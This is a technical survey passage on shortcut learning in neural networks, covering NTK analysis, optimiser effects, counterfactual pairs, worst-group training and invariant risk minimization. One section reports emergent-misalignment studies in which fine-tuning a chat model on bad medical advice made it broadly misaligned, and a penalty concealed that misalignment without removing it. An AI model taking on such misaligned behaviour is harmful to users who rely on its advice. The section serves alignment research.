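A signal can also be easy to learn for reasons other than simplicity. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how well a signal predicts the label from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In one experiment, the core signal predicted the label correctly 90 per cent of the time and the shortcut 85 per cent, but the shortcut was 64 times as large. The network relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would.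 In another experiment, a standard image network favoured the colour of a large circle over that of a smaller square, even when the square's colour predicted the label better.

The more reliable the shortcut, the smaller the advantage in strength it needs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a simplified network learns the spurious signal faster at first if that signal's strength, multiplied by its correlation with the label, exceeds the core signal's strength. A shortcut that is right 90 per cent of the time has a correlation of 0.8, so it needs to be just over 1.25 times as strong as the core signal.

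Hermann and colleagues found almost no such bias in linear models, whereas the linear model of Puli and colleagues failed badly. Differences in the data probably explain this. In Hermann and colleagues' data, both signals were sometimes wrong, and there were no separate noise inputs that a linear model could use to memorise the exceptions. No linear model could therefore fit every example, and the best solution did not depend on how large each signal was.

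### What a network learns fastest

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, describe ease of learning mathematically. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a training step on one example changes a network's output on another. It splits what the network has to learn into independent components, called eigenfunctions, each with a number called its eigenvalue. If the kernel stays fixed during training, the error in each component shrinks in proportion to

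e^(−ηλt)

where η is the size of the steps, λ the eigenvalue and t the training time. Components with large eigenvalues therefore disappear from the error first.

With B = 10 and S different from C in 5 per cent of examples, the two components of the two-signal example have eigenvalues of about 101 and 0.19. The component with the larger eigenvalue is nearly all S, and gradient descent learns it more than 500 times as fast as the other. When gradient descent has learned the first component but little of the second, the predictor is close to 0.9S. Learning the second component then shifts the weight to C. If S always equals C, the smaller eigenvalue is zero and this shift doesn't happen.

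Lim and colleagues analysed linear networks trained on clustered data, where a cluster with more examples has a larger eigenvalue. Most examples in a biased dataset fit the shortcut. They also found that the shortcut can keep its influence after training ends. Under squared error, if the cluster centres lie at distance 1 from the origin in perpendicular directions, a cluster with a share π of the examples gets a weight of π/(σ² + π), where σ² is the variance within clusters. With a variance of 0.01, clusters with 45 and 5 per cent of the examples get weights of 0.98 and 0.83. With a variance of 0.5, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09, so the larger cluster has about five times the influence.

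They conclude that margins are not the only cause of shortcut learning. As the penalty in spectral decoupling becomes very strong, the model's decisions approach those of a model trained with squared error, which can still favour the shortcut. This is consistent with the theorem about equal margins, because in the linear task of Puli and colleagues the core input equals the label exactly, so squared error also leads to the core signal alone. When clusters vary internally, no linear model can make all margins equal, and the best linear predictor for the training distribution under squared error may use the shortcut. For linear models, that reliance is a structural conflict, so choosing between equally good predictors would not remove it.

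In experiments with a larger image network on Waterbirds and CelebA, labels based on the shortcut matched the kernel's top eigenfunctions better than the true labels did. Lim and colleagues had found these shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so we would expect the network to have learned them, and the useful finding is their link to the kernel.

### Learning rate, batch size and optimiser

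The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that larger rates reduced reliance on spurious signals across many datasets and network types, up to the point where training became unstable. One dataset was a version of Geirhos and colleagues' stars and moons in which one example in ten did not follow the usual pairing of shape and position.

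Barsbey and colleagues suggest that large steps make a network's outputs grow quickly while it still follows the shortcut. The network then makes confident errors on the exceptions, and these add heavily to the loss. Suppose 2.5 per cent of the examples are exceptions and the network follows the shortcut everywhere. If its outputs have size 1, the exceptions account for about 10 per cent of the total loss. If they have size 5, the share is 95 per cent, and nearly all of the gradient pushes the weights away from using the shortcut. In their experiments, the peak share of the loss from exceptions correlated very strongly with accuracy on data without the shortcut.

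Puli and colleagues had also found that tuning the learning rate and weight decay (which shrinks the weights a little at every step) changed worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 points. They thought large values helped by keeping margins from growing, which is almost the opposite of Barsbey and colleagues' explanation. Both explanations could be right, but for different stages of training: outputs might grow quickly at first, then even out once the model has had to correct for the exceptions. The evidence does not settle the question, since Puli and colleagues illustrate their account with two training runs and Barsbey and colleagues mainly report a correlation.

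Noise in the gradient steps may also matter. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that gradient descent on the whole training set favours the shortcut, while steps based on small random batches favour the core signal. Their theory assumes that the network already contains a separate part for each signal. In their experiments with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced the bias towards colour, but adding noise to the images increased it.

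The clearest evidence that the search procedure matters comes from changing only the optimiser. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained a network on handwritten digits, each with one bright pixel whose position also identified the digit. They compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out how far each update moves the weights in different directions. When they put the pixel in the position for the wrong digit, the SGD network mostly followed the handwriting, while the Muon network mostly followed the pixel.

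Making the pixel brighter reversed the advantage. SGD tends to learn the strongest signal first, which helps when that signal is the handwriting and hurts when it is the pixel. Muon learns both at about the same rate. The safest optimiser therefore depends on the dataset, which may explain why Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam beat SGD on six datasets with spurious correlations, while Dragutinović and colleagues found a case where SGD did better than either Adam or Muon.

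### Narrow and broad solutions in fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one narrow field can make it behave badly in many others. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that it occurs in three model families and at many sizes, down to half a billion parameters, and that experts surveyed before the discovery became public had not expected it.

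In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) investigated why fine-tuning on narrow data so often produces broad misalignment. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general questions. Because the training examples were all medical, they did not determine how the model should answer other questions, and a model that gave bad advice only on medical questions would also have fitted them.

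Mixing in good advice on other topics did not produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. When a sixth of the examples were bad medical advice, the model still became broadly misaligned. When there were few enough bad examples to eliminate the broad misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time. Other researchers disagree about how well mixing in harmless data works. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traces much of the disagreement to the standard test, whose results change with the length of the questions.

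Turner and colleagues succeeded with an added penalty:

loss = (loss on bad medical advice) + λ × (change in behaviour on other topics)

The researchers measured the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models assign to the next token. With a strong penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a weaker penalty, some models also appeared to have no general misalignment, but it emerged when the researchers scaled up the weight changes from fine-tuning, which showed that the penalty had hidden the broad solution without replacing it.

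They then compared the two solutions. The broad one achieved a lower training loss with a smaller change to the weights, and its loss rose more slowly when they added random noise to that change. When they took a narrow model, removed the penalty and continued training, it became broadly misaligned. This resembles the two-signal example with a large B, where a small weight on S has a large effect. Turner and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves the model with a general concept of misalignment that is unusually effective at changing its behaviour. (The section on constraints when the signal is not known in advance covers attempts to remove such concepts during training.)

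Unlike the signals in that example, the two solutions do not fit the training data equally well. The narrow model's training loss was higher even after the researchers rescaled its weights to the best size. In the discussion below the post, one of the authors suggested that a narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others. If it misclassifies a medical question, it gives the bad answer a very low probability and incurs a large loss. A broadly misaligned model does not need to make this distinction. The authors had not yet tested this explanation.

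*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also found that a low training loss was hard to combine with good behaviour elsewhere. It tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one set of harmful data, and none gave better general alignment at a similar or lower training loss. Whether the narrow solution counts as near-optimal therefore depends on the measure used and how large a shortfall is allowed. Turner and colleagues' best narrow model gave bad medical advice about as often as their broad one. In the discussion below their post, however, one of them reported that the broad solutions gave more bad answers to held-out medical questions. The narrow solution also predicts the exact wording of the training answers less well.

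## Constraints that name the unwanted signal

Turner and colleagues obtained narrow misalignment only when they added a penalty on changes outside medicine. A team that knows which signal its model should ignore can add a similar constraint. The available methods differ mainly in what else the team must know or supply and in how they fail.

### Deleting the input

The simplest constraint is to leave the signal out of the inputs. In an appendix to *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues retrained their kidney-injury model without its timestamp. They trained one LSTM network this way, and it scored 0.368, while the 15 networks that received the timestamp scored between 0.346 and 0.366. (The lower figure is probably a mistake, as noted earlier, but the comparison depends on the upper one.)

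A network that receives the timestamp could compute the same function by giving the timestamp a weight of zero. One accurate run is therefore enough to show that the near-optimal set contains a network that does not use the timestamp directly. The lead of 0.002 is not by itself evidence of better performance, since changing only the seed moved the score by about 0.005 to 0.007 on the altered records.

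The run is much weaker evidence about reliance on the hour. D'Amour and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict the time of day from the network's internal state, leaving the network itself unchanged. The records divide the day into only four blocks, and the classifier picked the right one 85 per cent of the time. They conclude that other inputs carry the same information. The mix of tests is an obvious candidate, because hospitals run the large routine panels mostly in the morning.

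Like any probe, this classifier shows that the network encodes the hour, but not that the network's predictions depend on it. Only a stress test could show that, and the appendix includes none for this network. Of the two alterations described earlier, the first, which shifts the whole record by some hours, would be of little use because a network without a timestamp should receive nearly the same inputs after the shift. The second would be more useful because it also removes many of the blood tests that the network could use to infer the hour.

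In the two-signal example, deleting S leaves only a = 0, provided that no proxy for S remains among the inputs. Deletion also requires the signal to be a separate input, like a timestamp, rather than part of another input, like the background of a photograph. Khani and Liang show that deletion can lower accuracy, a result covered in the section on whether a constraint reduces iid performance.

### Pairs that differ only in the signal

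When a team cannot delete a signal, it may be able to vary it. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor counterfactually invariant to a signal Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Here X(z) is the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and nothing else had changed. For the cow program, the two inputs would be the same cow in the same pose, once on grass and once on sand. A team that can produce such pairs can penalise any difference between the two outputs:

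loss = (ordinary loss) + λ × average of (f(x) − f(x′))²

In the two-signal example, a pair consists of (C, S) and (C, −S). The outputs differ by 2a, so the penalty is 4λa². When S always equals C in the training data, the ordinary loss is the same for every a, so any positive λ makes a = 0 the unique minimum. The pairs supply the combinations that the data lack, so the method works without natural counterexamples. Xu and colleagues used a penalty of this kind to correct their audio-video network.

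The pairs are hard to make. Veitch and colleagues list the usual methods as editing the input directly (such as changing male names to female ones), using a generative model to restyle an image, or paying people to rewrite texts. If an edit also changes the core signal, the penalty discourages the model from using that signal too. Changing only one thing is especially hard in text, where almost any change of sentiment changes something else. Veitch and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Huang, Liu and Bowman in which training on rewritten sentence pairs did not improve generalisation on an inference task.

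Part of the work can be automated for images. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation uses a program that changes an image just enough to reverse the model's decision, then adds such images to the training data. If changing the background reversed the decision, the original label is still correct, and training on the new image discourages the shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared this method with four others on image tasks with few training examples and very few exceptions to the shortcut. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation improved generalisation the most consistently, and it was the only method that did not require the exceptions in the training data to be identified.

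### Ties in preference data

Training language models on human preferences raises the same problem, because people's choices can correlate with length or flattery as well as with quality. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, trains the language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Each answer has an implicit reward, β log(π/π₀), where π is the answer's probability under the current model and π₀ is its probability before this training. The loss is −log σ(m), where m is the preferred answer's reward minus the other answer's.

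Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, build on the idea of adding ties to such data. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ only in spurious content, with each answer labelled the winner half the time. Its average loss is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

This is lowest at m = 0, where the model is indifferent between the two answers. If the reward is a weighted sum of core and spurious features, the gradient of this loss on the spurious weights is

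(β/2) tanh(m/2) d

where d is the difference between the answers' spurious features. The core weights get no gradient, because the core features of the two answers are identical. In the two-signal example the margin of a tie has size 2a (with β = 1), so a tie stops pushing only at a = 0.

More preference data from the same source would not do this. In the weighted-sum model, reliance on spurious features persists even with unlimited data, because those features predict the winner directly or are correlated with core features that do. The best fit to the original comparisons therefore uses the spurious features, so the conflict is structural for that class of models. Ties must then worsen that fit. But the original loss is flat at its minimum, so a small weight ε on the ties changes reliance in proportion to ε and raises the original loss only in proportion to ε².

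The gradient formula also implies that training on a tie changes nothing if the model is already indifferent between the two answers. Moya and colleagues therefore propose ranking ties by the size of m and training on those with the largest values. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model to recommend one of two hotels. Quality depended on price, distance and star rating, while seven irrelevant fields, such as the age of the building, correlated positively with quality in training and negatively in the test. Test accuracy was 92.1 per cent with 500 ties chosen this way, compared with 74.6 per cent with 500 chosen at random.

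In a second task, the model had to prefer the safer of two answers. The safer answer usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test. The model trained with selected ties chose correctly 68.4 per cent of the time, compared with 59.3 per cent for the model trained with random ties, so even the better model was wrong almost a third of the time. The advantage of selecting ties shrank as the number of ties used approached the size of the whole pool.

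Every tie in these experiments came from a known operation that changes the spurious content without affecting quality. A program can delete emojis, but it is much harder to remove flattery or padding from an answer and be sure that its quality hasn't changed. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties for natural preference data.

### Penalties on input gradients

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, need no altered examples. They mark the parts of each input that should not matter and penalise the network for being sensitive to them:

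loss = (ordinary loss) + λ Σₙ Σ_d ( A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )²

The mask A_nd is 1 if part d of example n should be irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives to class k. The derivative measures how much the log probabilities change when part d changes slightly. The full formula also contains the usual penalty on large weights.

One test of the method used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square identified the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network reached 99.6 per cent accuracy in training and 55 per cent in the test. With the squares masked, test accuracy rose to about 96 per cent, the same as for a network trained on digits without squares.

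Ross and colleagues made tiny coloured images whose class could be determined by either of two rules, one about the four corner pixels and one about three pixels in the top row. The network learned the corner rule from every random start, so retraining with new seeds would never have revealed that the data also permitted the other rule. When they penalised reliance on the corners, the network learned the top-row rule. Marking the corners in about 1,000 examples, or 5 per cent of the dataset, was enough, and 50 were enough if every training batch included them.

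In the two-signal example, the derivative of the output with respect to S is a, and a penalty of λa² again leaves only a = 0. This depends on the output being linear in S. A flexible network's output could be flat around S = +1 and S = −1 and rise steeply in between. The derivative and the penalty would then be zero at every training example for every a, although reversing S would still change the output by 2a. Ross and colleagues note that input gradients can be close to zero far from the decision boundary.

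The penalty also depends on the input's scale. If the model receives BS instead of S, the derivative with respect to that input is a/B, so the penalty for the same reliance is B² times smaller. With B = 10, it is a hundredth as large. The penalty is therefore weakest for large inputs, which gradient descent already favours.

The team must also choose λ, and it cannot rely on ordinary validation data to do so if those data contain the same misleading signal. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two parts of the loss are about equal. When they raised it much further, the network did no better than random guessing. Masks are easy to draw for a grey square in a corner, but hard to specify when individual inputs mean little to a person, as with the numbers that represent a word.

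### Matching outputs across values of the signal

Pairs and masks both act on individual examples. If a team has neither but knows the value of the signal for each training example, it can compare whole groups. Veitch and colleagues penalise the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that is zero only when they are the same. For a signal Z and a label Y that each take two values, they consider two penalties:

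marginal: MMD between f(X) where Z = 0 and f(X) where Z = 1

conditional: the same comparison made separately among examples with Y = 0 and among those with Y = 1, then added up

The right penalty depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. In photographs of animals, the label causes the input, because the species determines the shape. The outputs of a predictor that uses only shape are distributed differently on grass and on sand, because there are more cows on grass. Among cows alone, however, its outputs should have the same distribution on both backgrounds, so the conditional penalty fits this case.

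Veitch and colleagues use product reviews as an example of the opposite direction, where the text causes the label because readers vote on whether a review is helpful. Suppose people who buy books write more cheerful reviews and vote more generously. Cheerfulness then predicts votes without causing them. If writing quality is unrelated to cheerfulness, a predictor that uses only quality gives the same distribution of outputs for cheerful and gloomy reviews, so the marginal penalty is the right one. The conditional penalty would be wrong because it compares reviews with similar votes. Among reviews with many votes, book reviews got some of their votes from generous readers, so the other reviews, which are gloomier on average, tend to be better written. A predictor based on quality would therefore tend to score gloomy reviews higher and be penalized for it.

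The two-signal example shows how badly the wrong choice of penalty can turn out. Suppose there is no noise, so the label is C, and S differs from C in 5 per cent of the examples. Among examples with C = +1, the output is 1 where S = +1 and 1 − 2a where S = −1, so the conditional penalty is zero only at a = 0. The marginal penalty compares the average output over all examples with S = +1, which is 0.9 + 0.1a, with the average over all those with S = −1, which is −(0.9 + 0.1a). If a can take any value, these averages are equal only at a = −9. The predictor is then 10C − 9S, which relies heavily on S, with a negative weight.

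Veitch and colleagues found something similar in experiments. They trained the language model BERT to tell from the text of Amazon reviews whether the product was in the clothing category, with sentiment as the unwanted signal. The category influences the text, so the conditional penalty is the right one. The marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives.

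In a cleaner test, the words "the" and "a" carried an artificial marker correlated with the review's score. After training with the conditional penalty, changing the marker reversed 1.4 per cent of predictions. The lowest rate with the marginal penalty was 2.8 per cent. Strong marginal penalties also reduced ordinary accuracy.

Satisfying even the right penalty is necessary but not sufficient for a predictor to ignore the signal. The predictor could respond to the signal in opposite ways on different examples and still produce the same overall distribution of predictions. The conditional penalty also works only if the data include examples where S differs from C. If S always equals C, no two groups share a label but differ in S, so the penalty has nothing to compare and rules out no value of a.

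### Training for the worst group

A team with the same information can instead change which errors count. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training examples into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious signal. They then minimise the loss in whichever group is worst, a method known as group DRO:

minimise over f: max over groups g of E[ℓ(f(X), Y) in group g]

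In the two-signal example, the error is 0.25 where S equals C and 0.25 + 4a² where it does not. Ordinary training multiplies the 4a² by p, the share of examples where S and C differ, so a wide range of a remains possible when these exceptions are few. The worst-group loss leaves out p, so with a tolerance of 0.01, a can be at most 0.05 whether the exceptions make up 20 per cent of the data or 0.25 per cent. If there are no exceptions, the group is empty and the constraint has no effect.

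That calculation assumes that the team knows the true error in each group, but the smallest group can be tiny. Only 56 of the 4,795 photographs in the Waterbirds training set show waterbirds on land, and a large network can memorise 56 photographs. Once it does, the training loss is close to zero in every group, so the group loss has little left to reduce. When Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence on CelebA, where the rare group is blond men, worst-group accuracy on new photographs was 41.1 per cent with either loss. On Waterbirds, though, the group loss raised it from 60.0 to 76.9 per cent.

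The remedy was to keep the network from fitting the training data perfectly. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, switching from the ordinary loss to the group loss raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 25.0 to 88.3 per cent and lowered average accuracy from 94.6 to 91.8 per cent. A much stronger penalty on large weights had a similar effect on the two image datasets but did not help on the language task. Worst-group training thus combines the group loss with a limit on how closely the network fits the training data, and that limit has to be tuned.

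### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, describe a method called deep feature reweighting. They start from a network that has already learned the shortcut and replace only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer. They train the new layer on a small set in which all groups are equally large.

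It can work only if the network has encoded the core signal without using it much. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on bird photographs in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4 per cent on photographs with mixed backgrounds, but 94 per cent when they replaced every background with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds almost as well as one trained on photographs without backgrounds.

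The table gives results they compiled for four standard datasets. MultiNLI is the sentence-inference task, in which negation words are correlated with the contradiction label. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy with groups weighted as in the training data.

| | Ordinary training | Worst-group training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 91.4 / 93.5 | 92.9 / 94.2 |
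| CelebA | 46.9 / 95.3 | 88.9 / 92.9 | 88.3 / 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 / 82.8 | 77.7 / 81.4 | 74.7 / 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 / 92.1 | 69.9 / 88.9 | 70.1 / 87.2 |

Retraining one layer does about as well on the worst group as training the whole network, and it needs group labels only for the small balanced set. The gains over ordinary training depend on how carefully one tunes the baseline. Puli and colleagues got 72.8 per cent on CelebA using the ordinary loss with well-chosen settings, so some of the 41-point gain there may come from comparison with a poorly tuned baseline.

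In the two-signal example, suppose the network has one internal unit equal to C and another equal to S. Refitting the last layer on data where C and S differ half the time gives an error of 0.25 + 2a², and a tolerance of 0.01 limits a to 0.07. If the network never formed a unit for C, no last layer can recover it. Kirichenko and colleagues came close to this case using images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label, they could no longer recover the vehicle accurately from the network's features.

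Retraining the last layer gives only a partial correction when the features are only partly adequate. Image networks tend to recognise objects by texture. On images whose shape and texture conflict, an ordinary network followed the shape 21 per cent of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34 per cent, and training the whole network on such images raised it to 81 per cent. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports a similar result from a study that included medical data. The method can raise worst-group accuracy, but the model remains susceptible to the spurious signal.

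Retraining the last layer on balanced groups helps because it gives more weight to examples that are exceptions to the spurious signal. Some researchers had found gains even with a held-out set as unbalanced as the training set, and called this a free lunch. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that features behave differently on unseen examples than on training examples, but their experiments did not support this. When the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set, retraining brought no improvement over ordinary training. The variants that seemed to need no group labels balanced the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the first network got wrong.

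Exceptions are also the data teams most often lack. Delzer and Bender tested both methods in a setting meant to resemble medical imaging, with little data and a shortcut that almost always holds in both the training and validation data. An automatic tool for finding the groups worked poorly when the signals were complex or the exceptions very rare. The validation data also contained too few exceptions for Delzer and Bender to reliably choose settings or compare models. Published results often come from datasets with many more exceptions available for tuning.

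### Robots that ignore their instructions

Some systems receive the core and spurious signals through different channels, and a constraint can use this separation. A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. If each task in the training data has its own camera angle or background, the model can identify the task from the images without using the instruction. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several such models on two simulated tasks filmed from different angles, then swapped the angles. One model, π₀, attempted the task that matched the camera angle rather than the instruction in 99 per cent of the swapped trials.

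Their remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the model's visual features. The total loss is

loss = (error in the robot's actions) + w × (error of the classifier)

Training updates the classifier's weights to reduce its error. The researchers reverse the sign of the classifier's gradient where it enters the visual layers, so training updates those layers to increase that error. The visual features therefore keep changing, and the instruction becomes a more consistent indicator of the task than they are.

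With scrubbing, π₀ followed the camera angle in none of the swapped trials, and its success rate on them rose from 0 to 48 per cent. Its success rate on ordinary trials, like those in training, fell only from 70 to 69 per cent. Scrubbing worked less well on a newer model, π₀.₅. One of its three seeds still followed the camera angle about 90 per cent of the time, and average success on ordinary trials fell from 66 to 45 per cent. On a physical robot, with cup colour and background as the cues, one small model's success rate on swapped trials rose from 0 to 100 per cent, but this result comes from a single training run.

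Gerigk and colleagues chose w separately for each model using swapped trials, so their results depend on already having a way to test for the shortcut. They have no reliable way to set w from ordinary trials alone. They also tried a more direct constraint, penalising attention to the images from the action-producing part of the model. That worked for the small models, but π₀ still followed the camera angle in 68 per cent of swapped trials.

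The training data contained no exceptions, so worst-group training would not have helped. Scrubbing still works because the researchers know which channel carries the unwanted signal. Scrubbing resembles lowering B, the scale of S, in the two-signal example. Every value of a remains possible, but gradient descent ends at a = 0.2 when B is 0.5, compared with a = 0.5 when B is 1.

### Whether the model turns to a proxy

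A constraint on one signal may move a model's reliance to another signal that carries the same information. Suppose the two-signal example also includes a proxy P that always equals S, all three inputs have the same scale, and every weight starts at zero. If C, S and P agree in every training example, gradient descent gives each a weight of one third. The two spurious inputs together have a weight of 2/3, and swapping them together gives a reliance of 4.6. After the team deletes S, the weights on C and P are one half each, and the reliance is 3. The weight on P has grown, as the objection predicts, but the model relies less on spurious information than before.

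Deleting S has almost no benefit when S has many proxies. If ten inputs duplicate S, deleting it lowers the reliance only from 7.7 to 7.6. A hospital record with hundreds of entries that vary with the time of day may be closer to this case. A gradient penalty on S alone has the same weakness, and so do pairs in which the team edits only S. Pairs avoid this weakness if the team recreates the whole situation, for example by photographing the same cow in another place, because that changes every trace of the background.

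Constraints on group errors are less vulnerable to a proxy such as P. Suppose the weights on S and P are a and b. In the group where S differs from C, P also differs from C, so the error there is 0.25 + 4(a + b)². Worst-group training therefore removes the reliance on both S and P, even if the team doesn't know that P exists. Retraining the last layer on balanced data does the same. Neither method helps against a signal that varies separately from S, such as a watermark that appears on photographs of cows regardless of the background.

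A constraint can succeed even if the signal remains readable inside the network. After task scrubbing, Gerigk and colleagues could still train simple probes to identify the task from the visual features, even in models that no longer followed the camera angle at all.

To constrain the kidney model more strongly, a team would first need to describe the signal better. Kidney injury was about equally common at all hours, so balancing the data by hour and outcome would change very little. The informative event is a doctor's decision to order a few specific tests at an unusual time. The team would have to define its groups or pairs by that combination of tests and timing, then decide how much of the doctor's judgement the model should not use.

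## Constraints when the signal is not known in advance

A team has to know which signal its model should ignore before it can delete an input, edit pairs or balance groups, and often nobody knows. In one collection of chest X-rays, many images of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin tube that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier can learn to rely on the tube, and it then does worse on patients who have not yet been treated. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) cites this case, which other researchers found by examining the images.

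If the tube and the collapsed lung always appeared together, the data could not show which one the team wanted the model to detect. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, call this missing information the underspecification gap. The information needed depends on the task. For example, a model should recognise birds by shape rather than colour or texture, but the opposite preference can be sensible for traffic signs. Methods for unknown signals must get this information from outside the pooled training set, and they differ mainly in where they get it.

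### Data from several environments

Training data often come from several hospitals, countries or years, and teams usually shuffle them together. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues argue in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) that shuffling discards information a team needs. If cows stand on grass in 80 per cent of the photographs from one country and 90 per cent from another, the link between cows and grass varies, while the link between a cow's shape and its label does not. Arjovsky and colleagues keep the sources separate, call each one an environment, and look for a predictor that uses only the stable links.

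Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), splits a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a final step w, which turns the features into an answer:

minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), provided that w minimises Rₑ(w∘Φ) in every environment e

Here Rₑ is the risk in environment e. The condition rules out features whose best weight differs between environments. It is hard to enforce exactly, so in practice they use a penalty:

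Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ (∂Rₑ(w·f)/∂w at w = 1)² ]

The derivative is zero if the error in that environment would not fall when all the outputs were made slightly larger or smaller.

The standard test, described in *Fishr* (2021), uses coloured handwritten digits. The model has to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random. Colour matches the label 90 per cent of the time in one training environment, 80 per cent in the other and 10 per cent in the test. A model that uses only shape is right 75 per cent of the time everywhere. One that uses only colour is right 85 per cent of the time in training and 10 per cent in the test.

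A simplified version with squared error shows how the penalty works. Let the label, shape and colour each be +1 or −1. The best weight for a single signal is its average product with the label. This is 0.5 for shape in both environments. For colour it is 0.8 in one and 0.6 in the other, so no single weight on colour is best in both. A compromise weight of 0.7 has a penalty of 0.04 before multiplying by λ, and its total error is 0.48 lower than that of shape. Shape therefore beats this compromise only if λ is above about 12. In the original experiment, which used a neural network and a different loss, λ was about 91,000, chosen by random search.

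Arjovsky and colleagues show that minimising the error in the worst environment would not have the same effect. It amounts to training on some weighted mixture of the environments, and colour predicts the label better than shape in every mixture of these two environments.

The coloured digits are an example of structural conflict, because colour carries information about the flipped labels that shape lacks. IRM can also help when the data permit reliance on a spurious signal but do not require it, provided that the signal's link to the label varies across environments. If the spurious signal S equals the core signal C in every environment, their links to the label are equally stable, so the penalty does not favour either one.

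### Too few environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows when IRM succeeds, assuming unlimited data from each environment. If the model is linear, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more environments than dimensions of varying features. Otherwise the solution relies on varying features, and a predictor that uses only those features can have a lower error than the right one.

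This could happen with the coloured digits if each picture also had a frame whose shade matched the label 80 per cent of the time in the first environment and 90 per cent in the second, the reverse of colour. If the two cues err independently, their sum predicts the label equally well in both environments, even though each cue's reliability changes. The best weight on the sum is 0.47 in both, so the penalty is zero, and the squared error is 0.34 per environment, compared with 0.75 for shape. IRM's objective is therefore lower for this combination than for shape at every value of λ. A third environment with a different balance between the cues could rule the combination out, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more varying features than a team has environments.

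Flexible models have a further problem. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a non-linear predictor can be almost optimal under the penalised objective and almost identical to the right predictor on the training environments, yet behave like an ordinarily trained model in sufficiently different environments. If the varying links reverse, its accuracy is close to zero. The penalty depends only on outputs for inputs like those in training, so it does not constrain a flexible model's outputs on other inputs. They extend these results to several alternatives to IRM, including one that penalises differences in error between environments.

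IRM can also discard the core signal. If two hospitals used different thresholds to diagnose the same disease, the link between a blood value and the diagnosis would differ between them, while the diagnosis's link to an irrelevant habit that both hospitals shared would look stable.

### Models trained to differ

Another approach is to train several accurate models that use different signals, then get outside help to choose between them. Teney and colleagues train models of the same architecture together and penalise each pair for responding to the same changes in the input:

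cos²(∇f₁, ∇f₂) = (∇f₁ · ∇f₂)² / (|∇f₁|² |∇f₂|²)

The gradient ∇f lists how much the output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. In the two-signal example, a model with weight a on S has the gradient (1 − a, a). For two models with weights a and b, the penalty is zero only if (1 − a)(1 − b) + ab = 0. If both weights are between 0 and 1, this requires one model to use only C and the other only S. The method finds the two ends of the range of reliance, whereas ordinary training with different seeds might give a = 0.5 every time.

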